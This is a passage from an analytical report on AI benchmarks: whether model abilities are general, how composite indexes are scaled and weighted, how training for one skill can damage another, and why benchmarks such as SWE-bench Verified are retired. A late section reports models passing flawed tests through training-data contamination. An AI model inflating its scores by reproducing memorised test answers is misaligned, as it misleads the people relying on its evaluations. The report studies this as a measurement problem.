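General ability may carry over between tasks, or models may improve across tasks because developers work on each one (the contingent world). Factor analysis can't distinguish the two, because both would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Burnham takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if general ability carried over everywhere. But he accepts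 that they might be getting broad improvement as well. Claude's later progress in mathematics fits either explanation, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly or made the model better in general.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether capability is one thing or several. If one general ability underlies performance on different tasks, a model that keeps improving at programming will also improve at work that nobody trained it for. If the abilities are separate, progress could still be broad, but only for as long as developers can afford to keep working on each one.

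Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that isn't in their training data. If their scores still correlate with general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which makes surprising failures look more common than they are.

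Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The overall results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. For one part, in which the model sees a grid of patterns and picks the missing one, the correlation was only 0.09. But that figure is based on ten models at most, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. That part also requires a model to read images accurately, so a low score may have little to do with reasoning.

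Researchers could also separate the explanations by comparing models of the same age, size and training budget. With those shared causes held constant, the models' strengths should be largely unrelated in the contingent world, while in the deep world a model that is ahead on one test should still tend to be ahead on others. Zhu's adjustment for release date is a partial version of this comparison. A single factor remained, which fits the deep explanation, but that may be because richer companies do more work on everything. The most direct evidence would come from training a model on one kind of task and testing whether it improves at others.

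### The problem of scale

Even if one dimension is enough to rank models, the size of the gaps between their scores may not mean much. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* relies on this when it reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If a point doesn't represent the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down, the two growth rates can't be compared.

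The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the equal distances come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, not from the data. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so the steps between them are equal. Someone could replace every capability and difficulty x with e^x, giving the models 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and put a logarithm into the formula to compensate. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the second step would be 2.7 times as large as the first. No benchmark result could show which set of numbers was right. IQ has the same weakness. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way.

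The same progress can look steady on one measure and exponential on another. In Ho and colleagues' data, an increase of about 0.19 in capability goes with a doubling of METR's time horizon. The essay notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI research. Hardly anyone would accept this, but the data don't determine which scale to use instead.

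The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale. Many benchmarks created since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multistep reasoning, which the reasoning models of that period were built for. According to the essay, these benchmarks also separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. That could make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration, although the essay calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

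The objection doesn't affect the order of the models and probably doesn't change the overall picture much. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so a differently shaped curve would move most of them only slightly. Readers can also avoid the problem by converting index values back into expected scores, as a chart from Epoch AI does for each benchmark. Anyone with access to GPT-5 and another model can check a prediction that one will score 88 percent on a particular benchmark and the other 33, whereas a claim that GPT-5 is "20 points better" depends on a convention.

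## Whether gains in one ability cost losses in another

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but a new model can still be worse than its predecessor at something. People call this a trade-off, which can mean three different things. A developer may have worked on coding and neglected writing (limited effort). A small model may not have room for all the facts that a large one stores (limited capacity). Or training a model for one skill may damage another (interference). Each claim requires different evidence and has a different remedy.

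| Claim | What would support it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited effort | The developer spends more on the neglected ability, which improves without a loss elsewhere | More money, time or staff |
| Limited capacity | Models of several sizes learn from the same text, and the small ones stay behind however long training lasts | A larger model, or a search tool |
| Interference | One model takes the same tests before and after training on a single skill, and some scores fall | A different training method |

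When one released model does worse at something than the one before it, it is rarely possible to tell why, because the developer has usually changed the size, the data and the training method at once.

### Limited effort: the writing of GPT-5.2

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said, "I think we just screwed that up." He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." He defended that choice and said he hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

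OpenAI's announcements fit this account. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it promoted the model as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. The GPT-5.2 announcement focused on spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects and mentioned writing only briefly.

Much of a model's style comes from post-training, which a developer may redo for each new model. A new model can therefore write worse than the previous one simply because the team spent less time on prose.

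Altman is a good source on OpenAI's priorities but a weaker one on whether they caused the problem. He cited no experiment, and limited effort is a reassuring explanation for a company to give because it implies that the problem is easy to fix. Arena's voters rank GPT-5.2 below GPT-4.5 for creative writing, but they rank the original GPT-5 lower still, so OpenAI's models had become worse at creative writing before the decision Altman described. The complaints also went beyond style. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* cites a reviewer who found that GPT-5.2 translated worse and contradicted itself when reading long documents.

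If limited effort was the cause, writing should have recovered once OpenAI paid attention to it again. The evidence for a recovery is mixed. The technology publication Every judged GPT-5.5, released later in 2026, better at writing than any OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. That places it above GPT-5.2 but not necessarily above GPT-4.5, which Altman had hoped a successor would beat. In *Sign of the future*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick was impressed by GPT-5.5's research papers and games but found that "the fiction is still flat."

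GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Zhao (赵), in *这个周末“首波测评”*, a Chinese round-up of the first 48 hours of testing, reports that several testers thought it wrote worse than its predecessor. Astra also set a record on one blogger's informal test of writing a four-part chorale in the style of Bach, where strict rules make many mistakes easy to spot. The article's summary mentions the decline in writing alongside a fall of about 80 rating points, but those points come from GDPval-AA v2, which does not test prose.

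These are impressions from a few reviewers, mostly formed within days of a release. They suggest that the writing of OpenAI's models partly recovered and then got worse again, which would fit a company shifting its attention between abilities. Interference is still possible, because heavy training on code and agentic tasks could have damaged the prose directly.

### Limited capacity: what a small model can't store

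In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with public weights that differ mainly in size. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these results, with both models at their high reasoning setting:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics, no tools | 92.5% | 91.7% |
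| SWE-bench Verified, program repair | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science, no tools | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| τ-bench retail, customer service | 67.8% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA, questions answered correctly | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| SimpleQA, questions answered wrongly | 78.2% | 91.4% |

The small model is almost as good at mathematics and program repair, but it knows far fewer facts. The last row, which OpenAI calls the "hallucination rate", is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that a model didn't get right, and by that definition the rate is about 94 percent for the larger model and 98 percent for the small one. The small model therefore gives more wrong answers mainly because it knows less, and only slightly because it guesses more. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it guesses less than the larger model. It answers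 15.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 29.8 percent for the larger model. Of the remaining questions, it answers about 63 percent wrongly, compared with 70 percent.

Longer reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size in mathematics. At the low reasoning setting, the larger model scores 50.4 percent on AIME 2025 and the smaller one 37.1 percent, but at the high setting the gap almost disappears. OpenAI reports that the smaller model writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. Tools can supply missing facts, which reasoning can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger model's lead falls from 4.0 points without tools to 1.7 with them.

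The design of the two models may explain why the gap is so uneven. Both use only a small part of their weights for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller. The larger model has 5.6 times as much room for storage but does only about 1.4 times as much computation per token.

Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. Training the small model took just over a tenth of the computing hours used for the larger one. Since each token needed only slightly less computing, the small model was probably trained on much less text. It also scored 13 points lower in customer service, so its weaknesses aren't limited to factual knowledge.

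Broader and newer comparisons also show small models trailing larger ones in factual knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with size among public models. In Yandex's 2026 tests, Qwen3.5-35B kept up with a much larger DeepSeek model at mathematics but fell far behind it on trivia, so the gap persisted in the next generation of small models.

A small model can reason well while knowing little, but this doesn't show that it would reason worse if it knew more. To find out, a developer would have to train several models of the same small size on different amounts of factual text and the same amount of mathematics. If mathematics scores fell as the facts increased, learning facts would be taking up capacity the models could have used for mathematics.

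### Interference: training that damages another skill

Interference is easier to demonstrate than the other two, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. A striking example is Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B, a general model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting model could hardly call tools any more, even when instructed to. They then trained it a little further on 100 recordings of a model searching a library of theorems.

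| Test | Qwen3-32B | After training on proofs | After 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F proofs found within 32 attempts | 14.3% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| ProofNet proofs found within 32 attempts | 13.4% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| Correct tool calls on a general test | 89.4% | 4.6% | 83.8% |

The 100 recordings restored most of the lost skill but lowered the model's score on one of the proof tests by two points. The recordings all concerned theorems and contained none of the general-purpose functions in the tool-calling test, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. Chung and colleagues conclude that training on proofs had suppressed the skill without erasing it. In this report's terms, the model still had much of the capability after its performance collapsed, and a little elicitation was enough to bring it out.

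That conclusion is probably right, though "100 recordings" understates the amount of training. The model went through them 128 times, for a total of 12,800 training examples. Giving the same recordings to a similar model that had never learned to use tools would show how much a model can learn from them from scratch.

Goedel-Prover-V2 is an extreme case because almost all of its extra training was on one subject. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary case. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on several collections of recorded tool use, each cut to 7,000 samples. Most of the collections raised its scores on GSM8K, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Every collection lowered its scores on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA,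 a test of everyday knowledge. Training for agentic work therefore seems to have improved reasoning and worsened the recall of facts.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the size of such losses most clearly, in a similar experiment in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small, already post-trained model, on recordings of tool use.

| Test | Before | After ordinary training | After entropy-adaptive training |
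|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| MMLU | 77.1 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| Following instructions | 81.0 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Chinese pronouns | 85.2 | 72.2 | 77.7 |

Ordinary training raised the model's score on tool use by 0.9 points and lowered its scores on the other three tests by an average of 6.3. More than two thirds of that loss came from the test of Chinese pronouns, and the loss on MMLU was modest. The model may also have had little left to gain from more tool training. When Diao and colleagues trained an older Qwen model with 32 billion weights on mathematics, its mathematics average rose by 22.7 points and its general average fell by only 3.2.

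The damage also depends on the quality of the training data. Shi and colleagues trained the finished version of Qwen3-8B, which already solved 37.0 percent of one set of tool-use tasks, on an older collection called ToolLLM, and its score fell to 0.5 percent. When they trained it on their own collection instead, the score stayed at 37.0 percent. A drop after training can therefore result from poor data, even when the old and new skills are compatible.

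### Why training causes damage, and how to limit it

Diao and colleagues trace much of the damage to places where the training text contradicts something the model is confident about. In their example, a model that would confidently write "ball" has to learn from a text that has "truncated icosahedron". For each token, ordinary training uses the loss

−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token in the text. If p is 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6. A large loss pushes hard on the weights, which the model also uses for other things.

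The researchers tested leaving out the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 percent for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave them. This almost eliminated the loss of general ability. In a separate test, they left out the 15 percent of tokens about which the model was least uncertain, whatever their probability. The small Qwen model's mathematics average then fell to 65.6, below the 68.3 it had before any training, and Diao and colleagues conclude that some of the contradictions are worth learning from.

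Their proposed method keeps every token and multiplies its loss by H, the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model gives 98 percent probability to one token, 1 percent to the token in the text and 1 percent to a third, H is about 0.04 and the loss shrinks from 4.6 to about 0.17. If it gives 20 tokens 5 percent each, H is 1 and the loss doesn't change. In the tool-use experiment, the method reduced the average drop on general tests from 6.3 points to 3.6, but it also reduced the gain from 0.9 points to 0.3. Diao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness: when the model is confidently wrong, the method shrinks the loss that would correct the mistake.

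**A separate part for actions.** Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dyad*, change the model instead of the loss. An ordinary agent writes out its commands with the same machinery that it uses for prose. Dyad adds a second network that turns the description of each available action into a list of numbers, z. When the agent has to act, the software compares each z with q, a list that represents the language model's current state:

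P(action a) = e^(z_a · q) / (sum of e^(z_b · q) over all available actions b)

Training can then improve the choice of actions partly by adjusting the second network. In 41 of 48 comparisons on agentic tasks the models had not trained on, Dyad did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Dyad also generally did better on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. After training in one of the two environments, every Dyad model scored higher than the original model on all three, while some models with ordinary training scored lower on knowledge or coding.

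Developers can freeze the language model and train only the second network, so that training cannot damage the language model, but the gains are smaller. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the score of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights rose from 45.7 to 48.8 percent with this method and to 53.8 percent when both parts were trained.

**Learning from one's own attempts.** Another approach is on-policy distillation, which Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cowork-Gym*, used for office work. They first train a copy of the model on agentic tasks in the usual way, and this copy becomes the teacher. A second copy, the student, starts again from the original weights and attempts the tasks itself. At every token that the student writes, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, and training reduces the difference

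sum over tokens v of T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v))

where T and S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the student splits it evenly, the difference is about 0.37. It is zero when they agree. The student thus gets corrections in situations that it actually reaches, and where it already agrees with the teacher, there is little to change.

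On ClawEval, a set of agentic tasks, the student's rate of succeeding in all three attempts was 4.5 points higher than the original model's and 1.1 points lower than the teacher's, so it kept about 80 percent of the teacher's gain. On GPQA Diamond, it stayed close to the original model and scored 4.54 points more than the teacher. That gap is only about nine of the benchmark's 198 questions, so chance may explain part of it.

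Developers also use this method to combine several specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that simpler ways of combining skills commonly produce a "see-saw effect", in which improving one area may degrade another. KAT-Coder's developers therefore train five experts, including one for terminal work and one for general knowledge, then have a single student learn from whichever expert fits the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for conversation, helpfulness and safety.

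Averaging the specialists' weights takes less compute, but it works unevenly. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), averaging kept 74 percent of one specialist's gain in understanding business material, but left the combined model worse than the starting model at general reasoning and agentic business tasks. Chung and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they blended Goedel-Prover-V2 with Qwen3-32B: tool use came back only as the proofs got worse. *Branch and Consolidate*'s full method, which alternates between merging and distillation, kept every ability at 98.9 percent or more of its specialist's level.

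This is good evidence that these skills can coexist in one model, and that much of the interference between them comes from how developers train it. Avoiding that interference costs money, though, because a team that trains five experts and a student has to pay for all six. A developer short of money may still have to choose which abilities to protect.

### How trade-offs fit with models that keep improving

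Gains in one ability do not necessarily bring losses in another. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for creative writing on Arena, has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience and comes second on ShellBench's everyday agentic tasks.

Successive models also tend to improve in many areas at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science, including 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model completed 72.6 percent of tasks in about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7 percent in about 75. A launch announcement naturally features favorable results, and the newer model did worse on GDPval-AA v2. Its 80-point fall on that test would mean, on a chess-style scale, that it wins only about 39 percent of comparisons with the older one. Even so, the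 improvements are far too broad for a strict exchange of one ability for another.

A growing budget can hide a trade-off. In this made-up example, how good a model is at something depends only on how much effort its developer spends on it:

| Model | Total effort | Spent on coding | Spent on writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, split evenly | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| New model with twice the effort, 80% on coding | 200 | 160 | 40 |
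| New model with three times the effort, 80% on coding | 300 | 240 | 60 |

With a fixed budget, any effort spent on coding is taken from writing. But the model with three times the effort is better at both, even though its developer neglected writing. Writing gets worse only if total effort grows by less than 2.5 times. Something like the middle row may have happened with GPT-5.2.

The same reasoning explains why abilities can correlate strongly across models. Let g be a model's general level, which rises with its budget, and t how far its developer favoured coding over writing:

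coding = g + t

writing = g − t

If the budget is fixed, g is the same for every model and the two abilities correlate at −1. If budgets and priorities both vary, and independently of each other, the correlation is

(variance of g − variance of t) / (variance of g + variance of t)

Even if every developer faced a perfect trade-off between two abilities, scores for the two would correlate positively across models whenever the models differed more in their general level than in their developers' priorities. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, which this simple account would produce if priorities varied about a third as much as general levels. A high correlation across models therefore doesn't rule out a trade-off within each of them. Differences in priorities would still leave a small pattern in the scores, and "Claudiness" may be one such pattern.

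Real trade-offs are milder than this, because training for one ability often helps another. The tool-use data that lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's MMLU score also made the model better at arithmetic word problems, and more computing during pretraining can improve almost every ability. But buyers can't count on a developer's growing budget to protect the particular ability they need. Search Engine Journal advises people who use ChatGPT for writing to retest their prompts whenever the model changes and to keep a fallback.

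## How the choice and weighting of benchmarks decides the ranking

Whoever builds a composite index decides which abilities count. The builder has to choose the benchmarks, how to convert their scores to a common scale and how much weight to give each one, and the scores don't determine any of these choices. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) says that people in AI are much better at raising scores than at deciding which scores are worth raising.

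### How a weight can change the winner

Suppose model K is better at answering questions and model E is better at agentic tasks. K scores 70 on question-answering tests and 40 on agentic tests, while E scores 50 and 62. If agentic tests have weight w and question-answering tests have the rest, the index gives

K = 70(1 − w) + 40w = 70 − 30w

E = 50(1 − w) + 62w = 50 + 12w

The two are equal when 42w = 20, which makes w about 48 percent. K leads below that weight and E leads above it.

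| Weight of agentic tests | Model K | Model E | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5 | 53.0 | K |
| 40% | 58.0 | 54.8 | K |
| 50% | 55.0 | 56.0 | E |
| 60% | 52.0 | 57.2 | E |

If E were ahead on both kinds of test, it would rank first whatever the weights. Weights therefore matter most when models are close overall but have different strengths, as the top models in a ranking often do.

### The weights of one index during 2026

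The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which VentureBeat says developers and business buyers watch closely, changed its tests and weights several times in 2026. Version 4.0, in January, dropped the exam MMLU-Pro, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench, all of which AI companies had long cited in their marketing. It gave agents, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each.

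The next table sorts the weights that Artificial Analysis lists for later versions by what each test requires.

| What the tests require | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 5.0.1 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Research problems in physics (CritPt) | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Stating facts from memory | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Not giving wrong answers | 4% | 5% | 5% |
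| Exams that mix knowledge and reasoning | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Answering questions about long documents | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| Short scientific programs | 8% | 10% | None |
| Creative writing | None | None | None |

Some of these tests could go in another row. Since version 5, models have been able to run code while they work on CritPt. Counting it as agentic would raise the agentic share of version 5 from 60 to 70 percent. Half the questions in HLE-Diamond, the remaining exam, test knowledge, so stored knowledge arguably makes up 15 percent of the current index instead of 10.

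If all the non-agentic weight had been counted as question answering, E would have led in June, K in September and E again in November, although neither model had changed.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 4.1 as a shift towards agentic work and removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the best models. In September it gave more weight to private tests, which developers can't easily game, and described the result as closer to real use. But the agentic share of the weight fell by ten points, because the new office benchmark AA-Briefcase gained 15 points while three older agentic tests lost 25 in total. Version 5 added two agentic benchmarks, and tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of its weight.

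These are sensible reasons for replacing a test, but they don't determine how much the new one should count. The weights of 15 percent for AA-Briefcase and 5 percent for AutomationBench-AA, the test of operating business software, are judgements that don't follow from anything about the models. Weighting the four categories equally is also a judgement, because it treats science as exactly as important as office work, which is true for very few buyers.

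Converting scores to a common scale can change how much a benchmark counts without changing its published weight. AA-Briefcase produces chess-style ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts with the formula (rating − 500) / 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points is then worth 5 percentage points on the benchmark and, at the published weight of 15 percent, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double both figures.

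Creative writing has no weight in any of these versions. GPT-5.2 ranked first when version 4.0 came out in January, and the index could not capture the decline in its writing that Sam Altman admitted that same month. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use but considers it more useful than any other single measure for comparing language models. It also publishes the individual scores, so buyers can apply their own weights or add a writing test.

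### Real models that changed places

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 1 and 3 September, changed places on the Artificial Analysis index within two months, apparently because the tests changed. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), many comparisons put Fable ahead by 66 to 61, using figures from an outdated version of the index. On the version current on 9 September, the models tied at 53. On version 5, released in October, Astra came second with 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable was not in the top three, so it scored at most 55, the third model's score.

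Other gaps changed size between versions of the index. On 31 May, under version 4.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by four points (57 to 61), according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. About two weeks later, under version 4.1, it trailed by ten points (46 to 56), though neither model had got worse. Raschka points out that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so a chart that mixes them is misleading.

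Version 5 also made models with public weights look much further behind. The best of them trailed the overall leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. (Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights.) The two new benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for more than 6 of those 12 points.

The leaders on version 5's individual tests were as follows:

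| Benchmark | Weight | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA, business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf, long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks in a terminal | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research in a terminal | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
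| CritPt v2, physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, factual knowledge | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond, expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six models from five companies each lead at least one test. Overall, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only 58 to 57. Opus scored 46 percent on FrontierCode and 59 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Astra scored 42 and 63. Moving FrontierCode's 15 percent weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would raise Astra's overall score by 1.2 points more than Opus's, which is about enough to cancel Opus's lead.

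Chance can also affect differences of this size. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks. If they are a sample of all the research tasks it could have included, a score of about 60 percent has a standard error of roughly 6 points, or 0.9 points on the index.

Changes in grading can also move a score by more than a point. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge models for three tests and updated the tasks and grader of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

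The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the data instead of using hand-picked weights, but its ranking still depends on which benchmarks it includes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164 on the full index. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The company Improvado found a similar split across ranking sites: Artificial Analysis rated the two models equally, Epoch AI favoured Astra, and Arena's ranking of agents put Fable first by less than the margin of error.

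Some index builders state their priorities openly. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they deliberately left out government and real estate. They think a test of the leading models should cover the work where those models will matter most, rather than every industry in proportion to its size, because many tasks can't justify the price of the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering, so a company that mainly writes software would have good reason to ignore the overall result.

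Most indexes leave price out of the score. On version 5, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points less than Opus 5.5 but cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest reasoning effort and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much. A buyer who plans to use a cheaper setting needs the ranking for that setting, which may be quite different from the headline ranking.

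### What developers show at a launch

Developers also choose which benchmarks to emphasize when they announce a model, but they have a stake in the result. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra by calling the model the most intelligent in the world. It led with scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

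Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, which made mathematics a good choice for a headline. Software engineering would have been riskier because Fable 5.1 led there. Improvado notes that every table showing Astra ahead of Fable came from a third party, which suggests that OpenAI didn't publish a direct comparison. OpenAI may not have had time to include Fable, which had been out for only two days.

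Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result also depended on the test conditions, because the model used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The software company MindStudio considers this reasonable, since products such as ChatGPT may work the same way, but it objects to OpenAI's chart comparing the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Some of the apparent progress could therefore come from the adapter, and the chart doesn't show how much.

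Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5.2 differently in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) lists its main selling points as a lower price than Fable 5.1's, up to 30 percent faster output, and clearer communication. Testimonials followed about problems it had solved and other models had not. Price and speed matter to buyers but aren't capabilities, and a testimonial describes performance on one occasion.

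The leading claims for the two models have no measure in common, so readers can't use them to decide which is more capable. Only the claim of "clearer communication" has much to do with writing, and it rests on testers' impressions. None of the claims concerns breadth of factual knowledge or how often the model makes things up, which together account for 15 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. A launch announcement shows what the developer thinks the model is good at, but readers have to look elsewhere for its weaknesses.

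### How a benchmark is retired

None of the ten tests in version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index remains in its original form. Artificial Analysis removed some because the best models had saturated them and replaced others with harder versions. It cut CritPt from 70 questions to 40 by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly in all five attempts. The shorter test separates the best models better, but a score on it no longer represents the physics problems the benchmark was meant to cover.

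OpenAI was unusually open about why it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the test explained the slow progress. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems it audited.

The 59.4 percent found to be flawed come to about 82 problems. In 35.5 percent of the cases reviewed, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem came from a code change that fixed three separate faults. Its description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

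If all 82 of those problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest score a model could fairly reach would be about 84 percent. The best models were therefore within a few points of the ceiling, and any model above it would have benefited from luck or contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a detail that was missing from the problem description but appeared in the project's later release notes, and GPT-5.2 mentioned that detail in its written reasoning.

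To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to draw out details that a model could know only from training. A judge model rated the answers, and a second model checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from some problems. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. It stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to do the same.

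The evidence is strong, though a company that retires a benchmark also decides which of its own scores the public will no longer see. Independent reviews are a useful check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI examined eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

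*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum. If the top models are level but far below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. By this definition, ExploitBench won't be saturated until several other models come close to Astra's score of 100 percent.

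To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R² = (s₁ − s₅)² / V

V = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

V is an estimate of how much the difference between the two scores would vary by chance. If a test has 400 questions and the top five models score between 88 and 90 percent, V is about 0.0098 and R² about 0.04, so saturation is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the fifth model scored 80 percent instead, saturation would be 0.45.

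Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more for saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. That count depends heavily on the square root in their formula. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, the number of questions, but the researchers used its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This makes 400 questions count as 20. Without the square root, the first example would score 0.44 instead of 0.96. When the researchers tried the ordinary version, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent stayed in the same class out of five. The order is therefore much more trustworthy than the claim that half of all benchmarks are saturated.

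Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion. Private questions can stop models from memorising answers, but scores will still rise as models get better at the task. The private tests in the Artificial Analysis index will probably need replacing too, and this may happen sooner because several agentic tests are small.

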